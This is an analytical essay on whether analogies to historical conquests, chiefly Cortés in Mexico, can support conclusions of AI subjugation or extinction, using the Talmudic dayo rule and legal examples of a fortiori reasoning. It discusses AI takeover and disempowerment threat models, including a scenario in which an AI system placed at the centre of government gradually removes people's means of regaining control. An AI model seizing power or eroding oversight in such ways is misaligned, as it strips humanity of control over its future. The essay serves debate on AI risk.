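# How far an a fortiori argument can raise the severity of an AI risk conclusion

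## What does it mean to argue from a past conquest to a worse outcome under AI?

To argue a fortiori (Latin for "from the stronger") is to reason that what is true in one case is even more surely true in another, because the second case has more of the property that made it true in the first. If a ten-year-old can lift a suitcase, a weightlifter can too. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) start from what small groups with modest advantages have done to large societies, and reason in this way about what a far more capable machine could do to everyone.

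The favourite example in these arguments is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men (Macmillan's textbook page *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600), 13 horses and a few cannon. By the end of 1521 he held the capital of an empire of several million people. The Spaniards won with technology and cunning that were "better but not that much better". In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the conquest to make a point about takeover, the usual word for AI systems seizing effectively all power against human wishes. Kokotajlo is disputing the view, described in a talk from the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that an AI starting in a laboratory with hardly any money would need a "god-like" advantage to outmatch the rest of the world.

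*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay that collects historical parallels for AI risk, takes the a fortiori step outright. Modest advantages in information, coordination and willingness to use violence let a tiny coalition redirect a whole civilisation. A superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond human ability, would have "a far larger gap in modeling power and strategic foresight". So it could steer human institutions wherever its objectives required. In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

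1. A few hundred soldiers with somewhat better weapons subdued an empire.
2. AI's advantage over humanity would be far greater than the soldiers' advantage over the empire.
3. So AI could subdue humanity.

The source is the case the argument starts from, here the conquest, and the target is the case it reaches, here AI and humanity. Both terms come from the study of analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general pattern: the source resembles the target in certain respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature "or some feature similar to" it. A difference between the two cases usually weakens such an argument, but an a fortiori argument relies on at least one strengthening difference, which gives the conclusion better support than it would have if the cases were alike. In the example, the strengthening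 difference is AI's larger advantage in power.

Some differences between the conquest and the AI case weaken the argument. Humanity today has thousands of times as many people as the Aztec empire had and lives on every continent, which presumably makes it harder to subdue. Anyone who uses the argument has to believe that the gap in ability between AI and humans outweighs these advantages.

The conclusion is also only about what AI could do. Kokotajlo claims little more than that, saying that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think and that a set of case studies "doesn't prove anything about AI". An AI could have the ability to take over without causing harm. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales makes a similar point by separating power over other people from power to get things done. He observes that a gain in the power to get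 things done need not take anything from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do a great deal, and the patients can do more as well. To conclude that a powerful AI would subdue humanity, one has to add the premise that it would seek power in ways that take it from people, or would use its power against them. The source case already includes that premise, because Cortés had set out to conquer.

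### How bad an outcome can be

Subduing people is only one of the things a stronger party can do to them. The severity of an outcome is how bad it is for the weaker side. Four levels of severity are enough to compare conquests with what people fear from AI.

- Displacement: the stronger party takes land or resources and pushes the weaker aside. British settlers in Australia seized the land of small, dispersed Aboriginal communities.
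- Subjugation: the weaker party stays where it is and lives under the other's rule. After the fall of the Aztec capital, as Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* relates, Cortés asserted Spanish authority even over the native groups that had fought on his side.
- Mass death: a great many people die, and others survive. Smallpox, which the Spanish soldiers carried, swept through the same capital in 1521 and killed thousands.
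- Extinction: every human being dies. For this there can be no human example, so writers borrow one from other species. Rats and brown tree snakes that reached islands wiped out native animals there.

One event can belong at several steps. Mexico is the example above of both subjugation and mass death, and the colonisation of Australia devastated the people it displaced. The order is also open to dispute, because it is based on loss of control and loss of life. Somebody who cares most about suffering might rank a cruel enough subjugation, if it lasted forever, as worse than extinction. But the order matters less here than the gaps between the steps. The gap between mass death and extinction is unusual because it depends on whether the last survivors die, and a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive.

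### Where disempowerment falls

Much of the writing on AI risk uses the term "disempowerment", which means humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. The term overlaps with the four steps but matches none of them exactly. Extinction is a form of disempowerment, and so is subjugation if it covers all of humanity and can't be reversed. A conquest that leaves the losers a real chance of regaining their independence doesn't qualify.

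*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people might remain numerous and materially prosperous but lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. As shorthand, the paper uses a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). A low score counts as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. An AI that does work people used to do therefore doesn't disempower them in this sense, as long as they can still challenge its decisions and change the arrangement.

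The means of restoring control could disappear without anyone being killed. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes a scenario modelled on the Manchu conquest of China in 1644, which began when a Ming general invited the Manchus in as allies against rebels. A government under severe strain might bring in an AI system as an emergency measure and place it at the centre of military, economic and administrative decisions. The system then gradually reshapes incentives, personnel and norms, until people could not restore the old regime even if they all regretted bringing the system in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes something similar in culture. Machines come to produce most of it, and it changes faster than people can follow. People become passive consumers, while systems shape their judgement and values for ends that are not theirs. In both scenarios, the loss is permanent because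 the institutions and habits of mind through which people might have objected have stopped working.

Bales's paper splits disempowerment into three conditions that can occur separately. Domination is another party's illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. People who work for AI employers at good wages but have no say in anything larger are disenfranchised, with little or no incapacitation. Bales sets extinction aside but notes that it would almost certainly end human influence. Disenfranchisement would also remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the decisions. Losing that safeguard raises the risk of extinction, but it doesn't determine what the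 AI systems would decide.

Some authors group extinction with permanent subjugation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, uses "extinction doctrine" for the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI and that this will probably end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The grouping makes sense for some purposes, because humanity loses its future as an independent agent either way, and a policy that prevents takeover prevents both. But it makes it easy to miss the step at issue here, from subjugation to extinction, because an argument that establishes "extinction or permanent subjugation" may have established only subjugation.

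### More likely, easier, worse

Suppose Cortés had landed with ten times as many men, armed with modern rifles. This is a small-scale example of a strengthening difference, and we can ask what it would have changed.

Five thousand riflemen would have made the conquest more likely, because they would have run much less risk than Cortés's actual expedition, which came close to failing. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs besieged the Spaniards in the imperial palace, and Cortés's men had to fight their way out of the city by night, with heavy losses. Kokotajlo says in the talk that they were nearly wiped out several times.

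Separately, rifles would have made the conquest easier. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault. With rifles, he could have won with fewer allies and in less time. Once victory is practically certain, more power can still make it quicker and easier, but can hardly make it more likely.

Rifles would not necessarily have made the outcome worse for the Aztecs. They would have let Cortés kill more people, had he wanted to, but they might equally have brought a quicker surrender and fewer deaths. What happened to the survivors depended on what the Spaniards wanted from them. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards worked through local elites and kept up the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. A better-armed Cortés with the same aims would have had the same reason to keep his subjects alive,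 since he needed them to work and pay tribute. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* even suggests that an easier conquest might be less cruel, because Cortés relied heavily on terror to intimidate enemies and win over waverers, and an AI that could easily overpower humanity would not need it.

So an outcome can become more likely and easier to bring about without becoming any worse. The point is easy to lose when people talk about "the risk of extinction", because that risk is a product:

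chance of extinction through takeover = chance of takeover × chance of extinction if a takeover happens

As an invented example, if the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and one takeover in ten would kill everyone, the chance of extinction by this route is 1%. If AI then becomes more powerful and the chance of takeover rises to 80%, with everything else unchanged, the chance of extinction rises to 8%, even though a takeover is no deadlier than before. Someone who reasons from Cortés can correctly say that greater power raises the risk of extinction in this sense. But the one-in-ten figure has to come from somewhere else, and if it were zero, a higher chance of takeover would not create any risk of extinction.

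Greater power bears on severity because it lets the stronger party do more. Cortés could not have killed everyone in Mexico even if he had tried, let alone everyone on Earth, but a sufficiently advanced AI perhaps could. Greater power therefore strengthens the argument by removing an obstacle to extinction, though it doesn't give the AI a reason to kill everyone.

The size of a result also need not be proportional to the size of the advantage. Another commenter on the talk suggested that once an advantage passes some threshold, how much a conqueror takes may depend more on how much there is to take than on the advantage itself. The commenter gave the example of the very rich, who were cleverer, luckier or more hard-working than the average person by enough to stay on top of an enterprise that could grow to the size of the world, but not by a factor of a million. This concerns how far a conquest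 spreads, not what it does to the conquered, but it is a reason not to assume that a thousandfold advantage must have a thousandfold effect.

### From "subdue" to "kill everyone"

Kokotajlo's post and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* both draw conclusions about control, which is what the conquests they cite show. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, holding that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). They do not base this on Cortés alone. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and turn the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This is a claim about what the winner would want and what it would do with the planet, and it neither follows from the argument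 from conquest nor depends on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects textbook guidelines for analogies, including the rule that an analogy is more plausible the weaker its conclusion. The conclusion "AI could subdue humanity" attributes to the target roughly what happened in the source. "AI would kill everyone" is a much stronger conclusion, both in the harm it describes and in replacing "could" with "would". It fits the general pattern only under the clause that allows the target to have a feature merely similar to the source's, and extinction is not obviously similar to paying tribute to Spain.

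The step from "subdue" to "kill everyone" needs justification. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish legal discussion, had a rule against the same kind of step in legal arguments. Under this rule, called dayo ("it is sufficient"), the conclusion may be no stricter than its source.

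## What is the dayo rule, and what was it made to limit?

The best-known statement of the dayo rule comes from a dispute about an ox, recorded in Bava Kamma, a tractate on damages in the Mishnah. The Mishnah is a collection of Jewish law that rabbis in the land of Israel completed around 220 CE. Rabbis in Babylonia later discussed the dispute at length in the Gemara, which reached its final form around 500. The Mishnah and the Gemara together make up the *Talmud*.

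Both sides in the dispute argue by kal va-chomer ("light and heavy"), the Talmudic form of the a fortiori argument. It applies a rule from a case where the law is lenient to one where the law is stricter, or the reverse. Moses uses one in Exodus when he asks why Pharaoh would listen to him if even the Israelites do not. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 25* counts ten such arguments in the Bible and over a thousand in the Talmud, so the rabbis had many chances to ask how far one could go.

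### An ox on someone else's land

The law of damages depends on how the animal does the harm. "Tooth" is damage by eating and "foot" is damage by trampling, which animals ordinarily do without meaning harm. "Horn" covers goring, pushing, biting and kicking, where the animal means to hurt. The first three times an ox gores, its owner pays half the loss, and only out of the value of the ox. After that, once the owner has had a formal warning, he pays in full out of anything he owns. The dispute is about an ox without such a record.

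As the rabbis read the Torah, it settles three of the four possible cases, and they disagree about the fourth.

| Type of damage | In a public place | On the victim's land |
|---|---|---|
| Eating or trampling | Nothing | Full damages |
| Goring, by an ox not known to gore | Half damages | Rabbi Tarfon: full damages. The Sages: half damages |

Rabbi Tarfon taught in the late first and early second centuries, and "the Sages" are colleagues the Mishnah doesn't name. Tarfon begins with the damage an animal does by eating or trampling. Its owner pays nothing for this damage in a public place but pays for all of it on the victim's land, so the law is stricter there. When an ox gores, its owner pays half the loss even in a public place, where the law is most lenient. Tarfon argues that the owner should therefore surely pay the whole loss if the ox gores on the victim's land.

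The Sages reply that it is sufficient (dayo) for the inferred law to match the law it comes from. The owner pays half the damages for goring in public, so he also pays half for goring on the victim's land. The Sages don't dispute the comparison between the two places, but it shows only that the owner should pay at least half on the victim's land, and Rabbi Tarfon concludes from it that he should pay in full.

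Rabbi Tarfon would need a further premise to reach that conclusion. Sion (2018), in *Logic in the Talmud*, states that premise as a requirement that the payment grow in proportion to the degree of liability. Even with this premise, the amount isn't obvious. For eating and trampling, moving from public to private ground adds the whole value of the loss. If we add the same amount to the half that goring costs in public, the owner owes one and a half times the loss, which neither side considers. Rabbi Tarfon stops at full damages because both sides treat that as the maximum, not because the comparison leads to that figure.

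He then argues from the same three facts in a different way. In public, the owner pays half damages for goring and nothing for trampling, so the law is stricter about goring. On the victim's land, the owner pays full damages for trampling, so goring there should carry at least as much. The source case is now trampling on the victim's land, and full damages for goring would not exceed what that case already carries. The Sages' objection no longer seems to apply, yet they give the same answer in the same words: half in public, so half on the victim's land.

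In *Shemini (5765)*, an essay from a series on Talmudic reasoning, Avraham finds this second use of dayo very puzzling. The medieval commentator Rashi explains that the second argument depends on the rule that an owner pays for half the damage when an ox gores in public, because that rule is the only evidence that goring is the more serious matter. The argument therefore can't conclude that the owner owes more than half for goring. Bartenura's later commentary, which accompanies the text in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5*, gives much the same explanation. Avraham develops this explanation by suggesting that the comparison with trampling may establish only that the owner owes something. The amount would then have to come from goring itself, where the only known amount is half.

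But the ruling undermines the reasoning behind it. If the owner pays half damages for goring on the victim's land and full damages for trampling there, the law is more lenient about goring, although the argument began from the premise that goring is more serious. Avraham answers for the Sages that such comparisons may draw only on laws written in Scripture, so an inferred law can't count against them. That may be sound Talmudic procedure, but Rabbi Tarfon seems to have had the stronger logical argument in the second exchange.

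We can test how reliable these inferences are by covering up a known answer in the same table and trying to infer it. The rabbis of the Gemara do something close to this. Suppose the Sages are right that an owner pays only half damages for goring on the victim's land. He still pays something for goring in public. Trampling on the victim's land costs him more than goring there, so he should pay something for trampling in public too. But he pays nothing, because the relevant verse describes an animal feeding "in another man's field", and the rabbis take that to exclude public ground. This kal va-chomer looks reasonable, and we know its conclusion is wrong only because we have the right answer from another source, which we don't have for AI.

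### Miriam's seven days

The rabbis of the Gemara trace dayo to a story in the book of Numbers. Miriam speaks against her brother Moses, and God strikes her with a skin disease. When Moses prays for her, God answers that if her father had spat in her face, she would have been ashamed for seven days, and orders the people to keep her outside the camp for the same period. An early rabbinic teaching in the *Talmud* treats this as a kal va-chomer. God's rebuke is graver than a father's, so one might expect fourteen days of shame, but it is sufficient for the inferred penalty to match the seven days in its source.

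Why fourteen? Avraham, in *Beha'alotcha (5764)*, collects the answers that medieval scholars gave.

- Rabbeinu Tam reasoned that every person has three makers. Father and mother each contribute five elements and God contributes ten, so God's rebuke should count for twice a father's.
- Hayyim ha-Kohen thought that by strict reasoning the penalty should last forever. He got fourteen days from the laws on skin disease, which never impose more than two periods of quarantine.
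- Nahmanides took doubling to be a common biblical turn of phrase.
- Shimshon of Kinon held that one may go up by a single level at most. If you try to add more than the source gives, he wrote, "you do not know how much".

The proposed lengths range from fourteen days to eternity, and the comparison between God and a father doesn't determine which is right, so each scholar had to take a number from somewhere else. A proportional conclusion about AI, in which the harm grows with the advantage in power, has the same problem. Suppose an AI's advantage over humanity were a thousand times greater than that of Cortés over the Aztecs. It's hard to say what would count as a thousand times worse than subjugation, or why that should be extinction rather than a harsher subjugation.

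The number fourteen does not appear in the verse. As Sion points out, the rabbis read it in. On the plainest reading, God reasons from seven days to seven days, so there was no higher figure to cut. The story is then an example of an inference that goes no further than its source, and it isn't clear evidence of a special rule that limits a stronger inference.

Still, the rabbis of the Gemara took dayo to be biblical, which left them with a puzzle about Rabbi Tarfon, who could hardly have ignored a rule of Scripture. Their solution is that he accepted dayo except where it would leave the kal va-chomer with no effect. In Miriam's case, on his reading, nobody would know without the inference how long the shame of God's rebuke should last. The inference suggests fourteen days and dayo reduces them to seven, but those seven still come from the inference. In the case of the ox, the Torah already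 sets half damages for goring, without saying where the goring has to happen, and Rabbi Tarfon's inference adds the other half. If dayo took that half away, the inference would have no effect, since the owner would owe half anyway. So here Rabbi Tarfon sets dayo aside and requires full damages.

The Sages apply dayo in both cases. They point out that Scripture also states Miriam's seven days, in the order to keep her out of the camp, so under dayo that inference adds nothing either. Rabbi Tarfon answers that the order was the result of applying dayo, so it can't be an independent source for the seven days. Bartenura's commentary in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5* records that the law follows the Sages, so the owner pays half.

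Rabbi Tarfon's exception is hard to defend outside the reading of a sacred text. Avraham asks why anyone should give up dayo merely because it makes a kal va-chomer redundant. We can do without an inference we don't need. The same applies to the argument from the conquest of Mexico. If it shows only that AI could subjugate humanity, someone who already believes this will learn nothing from it, but that is no reason to treat it as proving extinction.

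Dayo also allows a stricter conclusion that has other support. The rabbis of the Gemara discuss a case of ritual impurity, a status that objects can acquire by contact or by being in the wrong place. An early teacher had apparently used a kal va-chomer from small earthenware jugs to show that mats in a tent with a corpse become impure for seven days. Rabbi Aha of Difti objected that dayo should have limited the impurity to one day. He was told that the kal va-chomer had been about dead reptiles, which cause impurity for one day. For corpses, the rabbis had matched the wording of two biblical passages to show that mats become impure, and had taken the seven days from a verse about washing clothes on the seventh day. The mats stay impure for a week because of these biblical texts, so dayo doesn't shorten the period. Soares expects people to die as a side effect of an AI's use of the world's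 resources. Dayo doesn't limit that claim either, because the claim doesn't rest on a conquest.

### Punishments that no court may infer

A related rule goes further than dayo by barring courts from using a kal va-chomer to derive any punishment, even one no harsher than the punishment in the source case. Taragin's *Can a Kal ve-Chomer be Employed to Administer Monetary Compensation* traces the rule to two prohibitions in the Torah, one against a man having relations with his half-sister and the other against relations with his full sister. The rabbis reasoned that the Torah would not have needed to mention both if courts could infer the punishment for the second offence from the first, so they concluded that courts could not make that inference.

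The scholar Yosef Engel listed three reasons for the dayo rule, and Avraham discusses them in the column *Included in Two Hundred Is a Maneh*. The first is that the inference might contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. The second is that the penalty for the lighter offence might be the wrong one for the graver offence. The third is that Scripture decrees the rule. Avraham objects that a decree is the source of a rule and doesn't explain it, which leaves the first two reasons.

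Taragin connects the fear of a flawed inference to whether a court can undo its mistake. It can return money, but it can't reverse a wrongful flogging or execution. This would explain why the Babylonian rabbis were willing to infer payments for damage, as everyone does in the dispute about the ox. Taragin also offers the explanation that such payments compensate the victim and so aren't punishments. Rashi thought the problem was authority, because a kal va-chomer is a person's own reasoning and a court needs a weightier basis for punishment.

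The worry that a graver offence may call for a different response leads to some surprising law. Witnesses who plot to have an innocent person executed are liable to the same penalty, but Maimonides ruled that a court executes them only if it exposes the plot before the victim dies. According to Hadran's *Makkot 5*, the Pharisees held the same view, while the Sadducees held that the witnesses die only if the victim has been put to death. Maimonides also ruled that a man who gives some of his children to the god Molech is liable to stoning, but is exempt if he gives all of them.

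These exemptions look absurd if a worse crime must always bring at least as heavy a penalty. One traditional explanation, which Avraham reports in the column, is that execution by a court atones for the crime. On this account, some crimes are too terrible for the criminal to be allowed that atonement, so the court leaves his punishment to God.

Avraham's secular example is easier to accept. According to the column, Belgium once banned the sale of two litres of wine at a time. A man who wanted ten litres went to court after a seller refused him, and won. The law was meant to stop workers from drinking away their weekly wages in the pub, and somebody who buys ten litres is presumably stocking a cellar. The larger purchase was a different kind of act, so the ban did not cover it, even though ten litres contain two and by arithmetic alone the ban should have applied all the more.

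This objection to an a fortiori argument is more serious than dayo, which at least allows the conclusion to be as severe as the source. If a large enough difference in degree can change what kind of case it is, the target may not even share the source's result. The Spaniards needed labour and tribute, but an AI with an overwhelming advantage might not. In that case, the gap in power that was supposed to strengthen the argument would remove the reason for subjugation, and we couldn't infer from the conquest whether the AI would kill people, ignore them or look after them.

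### Logic, decree or restraint

There are three main explanations of what dayo is, and they differ on whether it applies outside Jewish law.

The first is that dayo is a rule of logic. Avraham quotes a medieval work attributed to the philosopher Gersonides: "An inference contains no more than what is found in its premises." My Jewish Learning gives the example of a person who touches a corpse and becomes unclean for seven days. If moving a corpse is more serious, it must make a person unclean for at least seven days. The period might be fourteen days, but the argument doesn't establish that.

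The scholar Hyam Maccoby took the strongest version of this view, that a kal va-chomer can never logically go beyond what its premise gives. Wiseman (2010), in *A Contemporary Examination of the A Fortiori Argument Involving Jewish Traditions*, considers this extreme. Wiseman holds that the conclusion can carry either the same result or one scaled to the difference between the cases, and that choosing the amount takes a separate decision based on the facts. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if the amount takes a separate decision, the comparison alone hasn't settled it, which is most of Maccoby's point. Wiseman is right, though, that there may be other grounds for a higher figure.

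Dayo can't rest on logic alone, even in the first exchange about the ox. The comparison shows that the owner owes at least half, so he could owe half or the full amount. The Sages rule that he owes exactly half. A court has to name a sum, and it needs some further reason to choose the lowest one the argument allows.

A scriptural decree would supply that reason. Several medieval authorities understood dayo this way, and Avraham thinks this is the best account of the Sages' view. On this account, a kal va-chomer only draws attention to two laws that belong together, and dayo then makes them equal, so we shouldn't look for logic in it. Franks takes a similar view of Talmudic inference in general in *The Realm of the Sacred, wherein We may not Draw an Inference*. He describes the rules as tools for getting law out of a sacred text. The rabbis learned them as part of a tradition they believed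 to be divine, and the rules don't have to make sense as logic.

The third explanation is that dayo is a moral principle of restraint. Sion argues that it requires a court to take the less strict option whenever its reasoning leaves a choice, to avoid the risk of an unjust penalty. This explanation has the advantage of covering both of the Sages' replies. In the first, they choose the weaker of two possible conclusions. In the second, they refuse to generalise about how serious goring is, because doing so would lead to a heavier payment.

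Restraint may not have been the motive in every case. The rabbis of the Gemara also apply dayo to the impurity of mats, where nobody is on trial, although a strict ruling would be a nuisance to the owner. And in the case of the ox, if the owner pays half, the victim bears the other half of the loss, so the Sages were lenient only to the defendant. That is a natural choice for a court, since Jewish law, like many other legal systems, puts the burden of proof on the person who claims the money.

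The Sages' first reply to Rabbi Tarfon is consistent with all three explanations. Their second reply is the better test, and the logical explanation fits it poorly, because Rabbi Tarfon's second argument didn't go beyond its source. So the rule the Sages applied was probably not purely logical. But part of it could still be. They pointed out in the first exchange that a comparison which proves "at least half" doesn't prove "all", and that would hold whether or not Scripture had decreed anything.

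### From a court to a forecast

If dayo is a decree about how to read the Torah, it doesn't apply to AI. The other two explanations could apply to forecasts, but one holds up much better than the other.

Restraint makes sense in a court because a court that overreaches takes money from someone who doesn't owe it, or does something worse. A forecaster who overreaches also does some harm, but one who stops short may leave people unprepared. Suppose a storm once flooded a town to a depth of two metres, and a stronger one is coming. If people know only that the new storm is stronger, they can infer that the water will probably reach at least two metres. If they reasoned as the Sages did about the ox, they would prepare for exactly two metres, because nobody had proved any more, and people in houses that flood at three metres would stay at home.

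Suppose that evacuating those houses would cost $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the water reached three metres. Evacuation is then worth the money on average if the chance of a three-metre flood is above 2%, but no decent court would convict someone on a 2% chance of guilt. The thresholds differ because of the harm done by being wrong in each direction, not because of the quality of the evidence. For extinction, the harm from being unprepared is about as great as it could be.

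Assuming the worst would be the opposite mistake. False alarms waste money and erode trust, and people who are certain of extinction may neglect safeguards against lasting subjugation, or accept drastic measures they would otherwise refuse. More importantly, the $50 million is a reason to evacuate, but it doesn't make the water more likely to reach three metres. A forecaster who raises the estimate because the outcome would be terrible makes the same kind of error as one who lowers it out of restraint.

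The logical explanation transfers much better to AI risk, because it concerns what a comparison can show, which doesn't depend on who is asking or how they will use the answer. On its own, the conquest of Mexico can support a conclusion of subjugation but not of extinction.

Dayo doesn't rule out extinction either. Citing it to argue that AI would stop at subjugation would misuse the logic as badly as citing Cortés to prove that everyone will die. The Sages had to settle on one figure, but a forecaster can assign probabilities to subjugation, extinction and neither, and revise them as other evidence comes in. The people in the flooded town could get a much better estimate than "at least two metres" by measuring the wind and the tide, just as the rabbis found seven days for the mats once they looked beyond the kal va-chomer.

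Another option is to change the source, as Rabbi Tarfon did in his second attempt. A person who is told that Cortés shows only subjugation can start instead from the brown tree snakes that wiped out native animals on an island. Extinction is then no more severe than what the source showed, so dayo, as a rule of logic, does not block the conclusion. The Sages had a reply to this move, but it is the hardest of their replies to justify as logic. Anyone who wants to resist the argument from the snakes has to explain why an AI among humans would be unlike a snake among birds.

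## Why does an a fortiori argument carry over only the result its source showed?

The logical part of dayo is that a comparison which proves "at least half" doesn't prove "all". The same limit applies outside Jewish reasoning, to a fortiori arguments about drinks, prices and divorce settlements. To see where it comes from, we have to write out the premises that people usually leave unstated in these arguments.

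### Cider and whisky

The legal theorist Duarte d'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, does this for an everyday remark about a friend: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." He adapted the remark from the scholar David Daube, whose version was about a teetotaller. He had to remove that detail because a teetotaller refuses whisky whatever he thinks of cider, so the cider would play no part in the argument.

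Without the detail, refusing cider is perfectly compatible with drinking whisky. The friend might simply dislike apples. The inference works only if he objects to the alcohol, and then it runs as follows:

1. There is some strength of alcohol at or above which the friend refuses a drink.
2. Cider reaches that strength.
3. Whisky is stronger than cider.
4. So whisky reaches that strength too.
5. So the friend will refuse whisky.

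The threshold is the strength of drink at which he starts refusing. If the three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But the original remark gave only two results, that the friend refuses cider and that he will refuse whisky, and the listener had to work out the premises that connect them.

The speaker only needs to know that cider is already too strong and that whisky is stronger, not where the threshold is or how strong whisky is. Duarte d'Almeida thinks people argue a fortiori mainly because it lets them settle a case without measuring it. In *Davies v Jenkins* (1900), an English court had to decide whether the words "2 horses, 4 cows" described some livestock precisely enough to satisfy a statute. An earlier court had ruled that "21 milch cows" was too vague, and a judge in that case had remarked that horses need a fuller description than cows, since people usually mention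 a horse's colour. So "2 horses" was too vague as well, and the court never had to say what a good enough description of a horse would be.

The argument from the conquest of Mexico has the same form, and it too can be made without measuring the advantage. Nobody knows how large an advantage a small group needs to subdue a society, or how large an AI's advantage would be, but the argument requires only that some advantage is enough, that Cortés had it, and that an AI would have more.

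The result doesn't grow because it comes from the premise about what happens to anything that reaches the threshold. The comparison between source and target shows only that the target reaches the threshold too. We can infer that the friend will do with whisky what he did with cider, but not that the extra alcohol will make him do something more extreme, such as throwing the glass at the wall.

An a fortiori argument also has to rank its cases on the right scale, which is surprisingly easy to get wrong. In an insurance case that began in 1919, the question was whether drums of petrol in the hold of a wooden ship had substantially increased the insurer's risk. Lord Justice Younger saw that the answer depended on how much danger the petrol added. Petrol would substantially increase the risk on an iron ship, which might survive a fire without it. This wooden ship, carrying its own fuel oil and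 600 tons of claret staves, would have been lost long before the flames reached the drums, so the petrol added less danger than it would have on an iron ship. The argument that petrol must increase the risk even more on a wooden ship, because wood burns better than iron, failed because it ranked the ships by how well they burn.

Some a fortiori arguments have no suitable scale. Rabbi Jose ben Taddai of Tiberias argued, apparently as a parody, that he was permitted his own wife but could not marry her daughter, so he surely could not marry the daughter of his neighbour's wife, since the neighbour's wife was herself forbidden to him. By this reasoning a man could marry only the daughters of unmarried mothers, widows and divorcees. A man may not marry his own daughter because she is his daughter, and his neighbour's daughter is not related to him to any degree. According to the scholar Hyam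 Maccoby, whom Duarte d'Almeida cites, the other rabbis excommunicated Jose for this argument.

A power advantage is a reasonable scale for judging whether one side can subdue another, but whether the winner will kill everybody might depend more on what the winner wants. An argument that moves from subjugation to extinction may therefore have switched scales.

### What "all the more" means

The phrase "all the more" partly explains why people are tempted to draw a larger conclusion. Saying that AI could subdue humanity "all the more" sounds as though the result should be larger too.

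Duarte d'Almeida takes the phrase "all the more" seriously but doesn't think it describes the size of the result, because many results have no size. For example, a court either has the power to review a decision or doesn't. The phrase also can't mean that the inference is logically stronger for whisky than for cider, because both inferences are deductively valid and no inference is logically stronger than a valid one.

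He suggests that the conclusion about the target can be harder to defeat than the one about the source. Suppose the friend avoids strong drinks because they give him headaches, but his son makes wine and would love his opinion of a new bottle. The friend might drink it for his son's sake. If stronger drinks give him worse headaches, fewer reasons would persuade him to drink whisky than to drink cider.

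This sense of "all the more" needs an extra premise, because every drink above the threshold might give the friend the same headache, and then it would be no harder to talk him into whisky than into cider. The premise about the threshold also has to change slightly, to say that he refuses any drink of that strength unless something outweighs his reasons.

Sion (2018), in *Exposing Fake Logic*, a self-published and very hostile reply, rejects all this. Sion regards the conclusion as exactly as certain as the premises, and points out that if the father will drink a strong wine to please his son, we can no longer use his refusal of cider to predict what he will do with stronger drinks. Sion is right if the premises allow no exceptions. But hardly any premise about people or wars is like that, and once a rule has exceptions, it makes sense to ask under how many of them the conclusion about a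 given case would still hold. Duarte d'Almeida's account therefore seems more useful here, though neither writer thinks that "all the more" makes the result bigger.

A few changes of luck or loyalty could have stopped Cortés's conquest, but a conqueror with a much greater advantage could lose an ally or a battle and still win. So "all the more could AI subdue humanity" can sensibly mean that fewer things could prevent it, which is a claim about how likely subjugation is.

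### A widow's extra £100,000

In *Re Besterman*, a 1983 case in the English Court of Appeal, the plaintiff wanted an a fortiori argument to carry over more than its source showed. Her husband had left about £1.5 million, and she thought the £259,000 she had received, a little over a sixth, was far too low.

Her lawyer said that £350,000 would have been appropriate if the marriage had ended in divorce. He argued that it would be strange for a wife who had behaved impeccably in a happy marriage to receive less than one whose own bad behaviour had perhaps ended hers. This is an ordinary a fortiori argument for at least £350,000. But he then claimed that the same reasoning made £450,000 the right figure when the marriage ended in death.

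Lord Justice Oliver could not accept that the widow "must be entitled to more" simply because her marriage had not ended in divorce, and he remarked that the lawyer had arrived at the additional £100,000 "perhaps rather arbitrarily". Duarte d'Almeida agrees. The comparison might have justified giving the widow as much as a divorced wife, but not more. She may still have deserved £450,000, or some other larger sum, but she would have needed "a separate argument" to show it.

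A widow claiming against an estate could be awarded well over what she would have received in a divorce, because the two kinds of claim were decided by different tests. According to the case note *Re Besterman, decd*, Oliver explained that a divorce court had to put the couple, as far as was practicable and just, in the financial position they would have had if the marriage had not broken down. When a widow claimed against an estate, the divorce figure was a very important factor, but the main question was what was reasonable in all the circumstances. In *Re Bunning, deceased; Bunning v Salmon* (1984), Mr Justice Vinelott calculated that the widow would have received at most £36,000 in a divorce, and awarded her £60,000.

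That is two-thirds more than the divorce figure, whereas Mrs Besterman's lawyer had asked for about 29% more. If the Bunning ratio applied to the Besterman marriage, £350,000 would become roughly £583,000. Nobody would expect it to apply, because the judges had to assess each widow's circumstances, and these differed. We can know that a widow's claim is stronger than a divorced wife's without knowing how much stronger it is.

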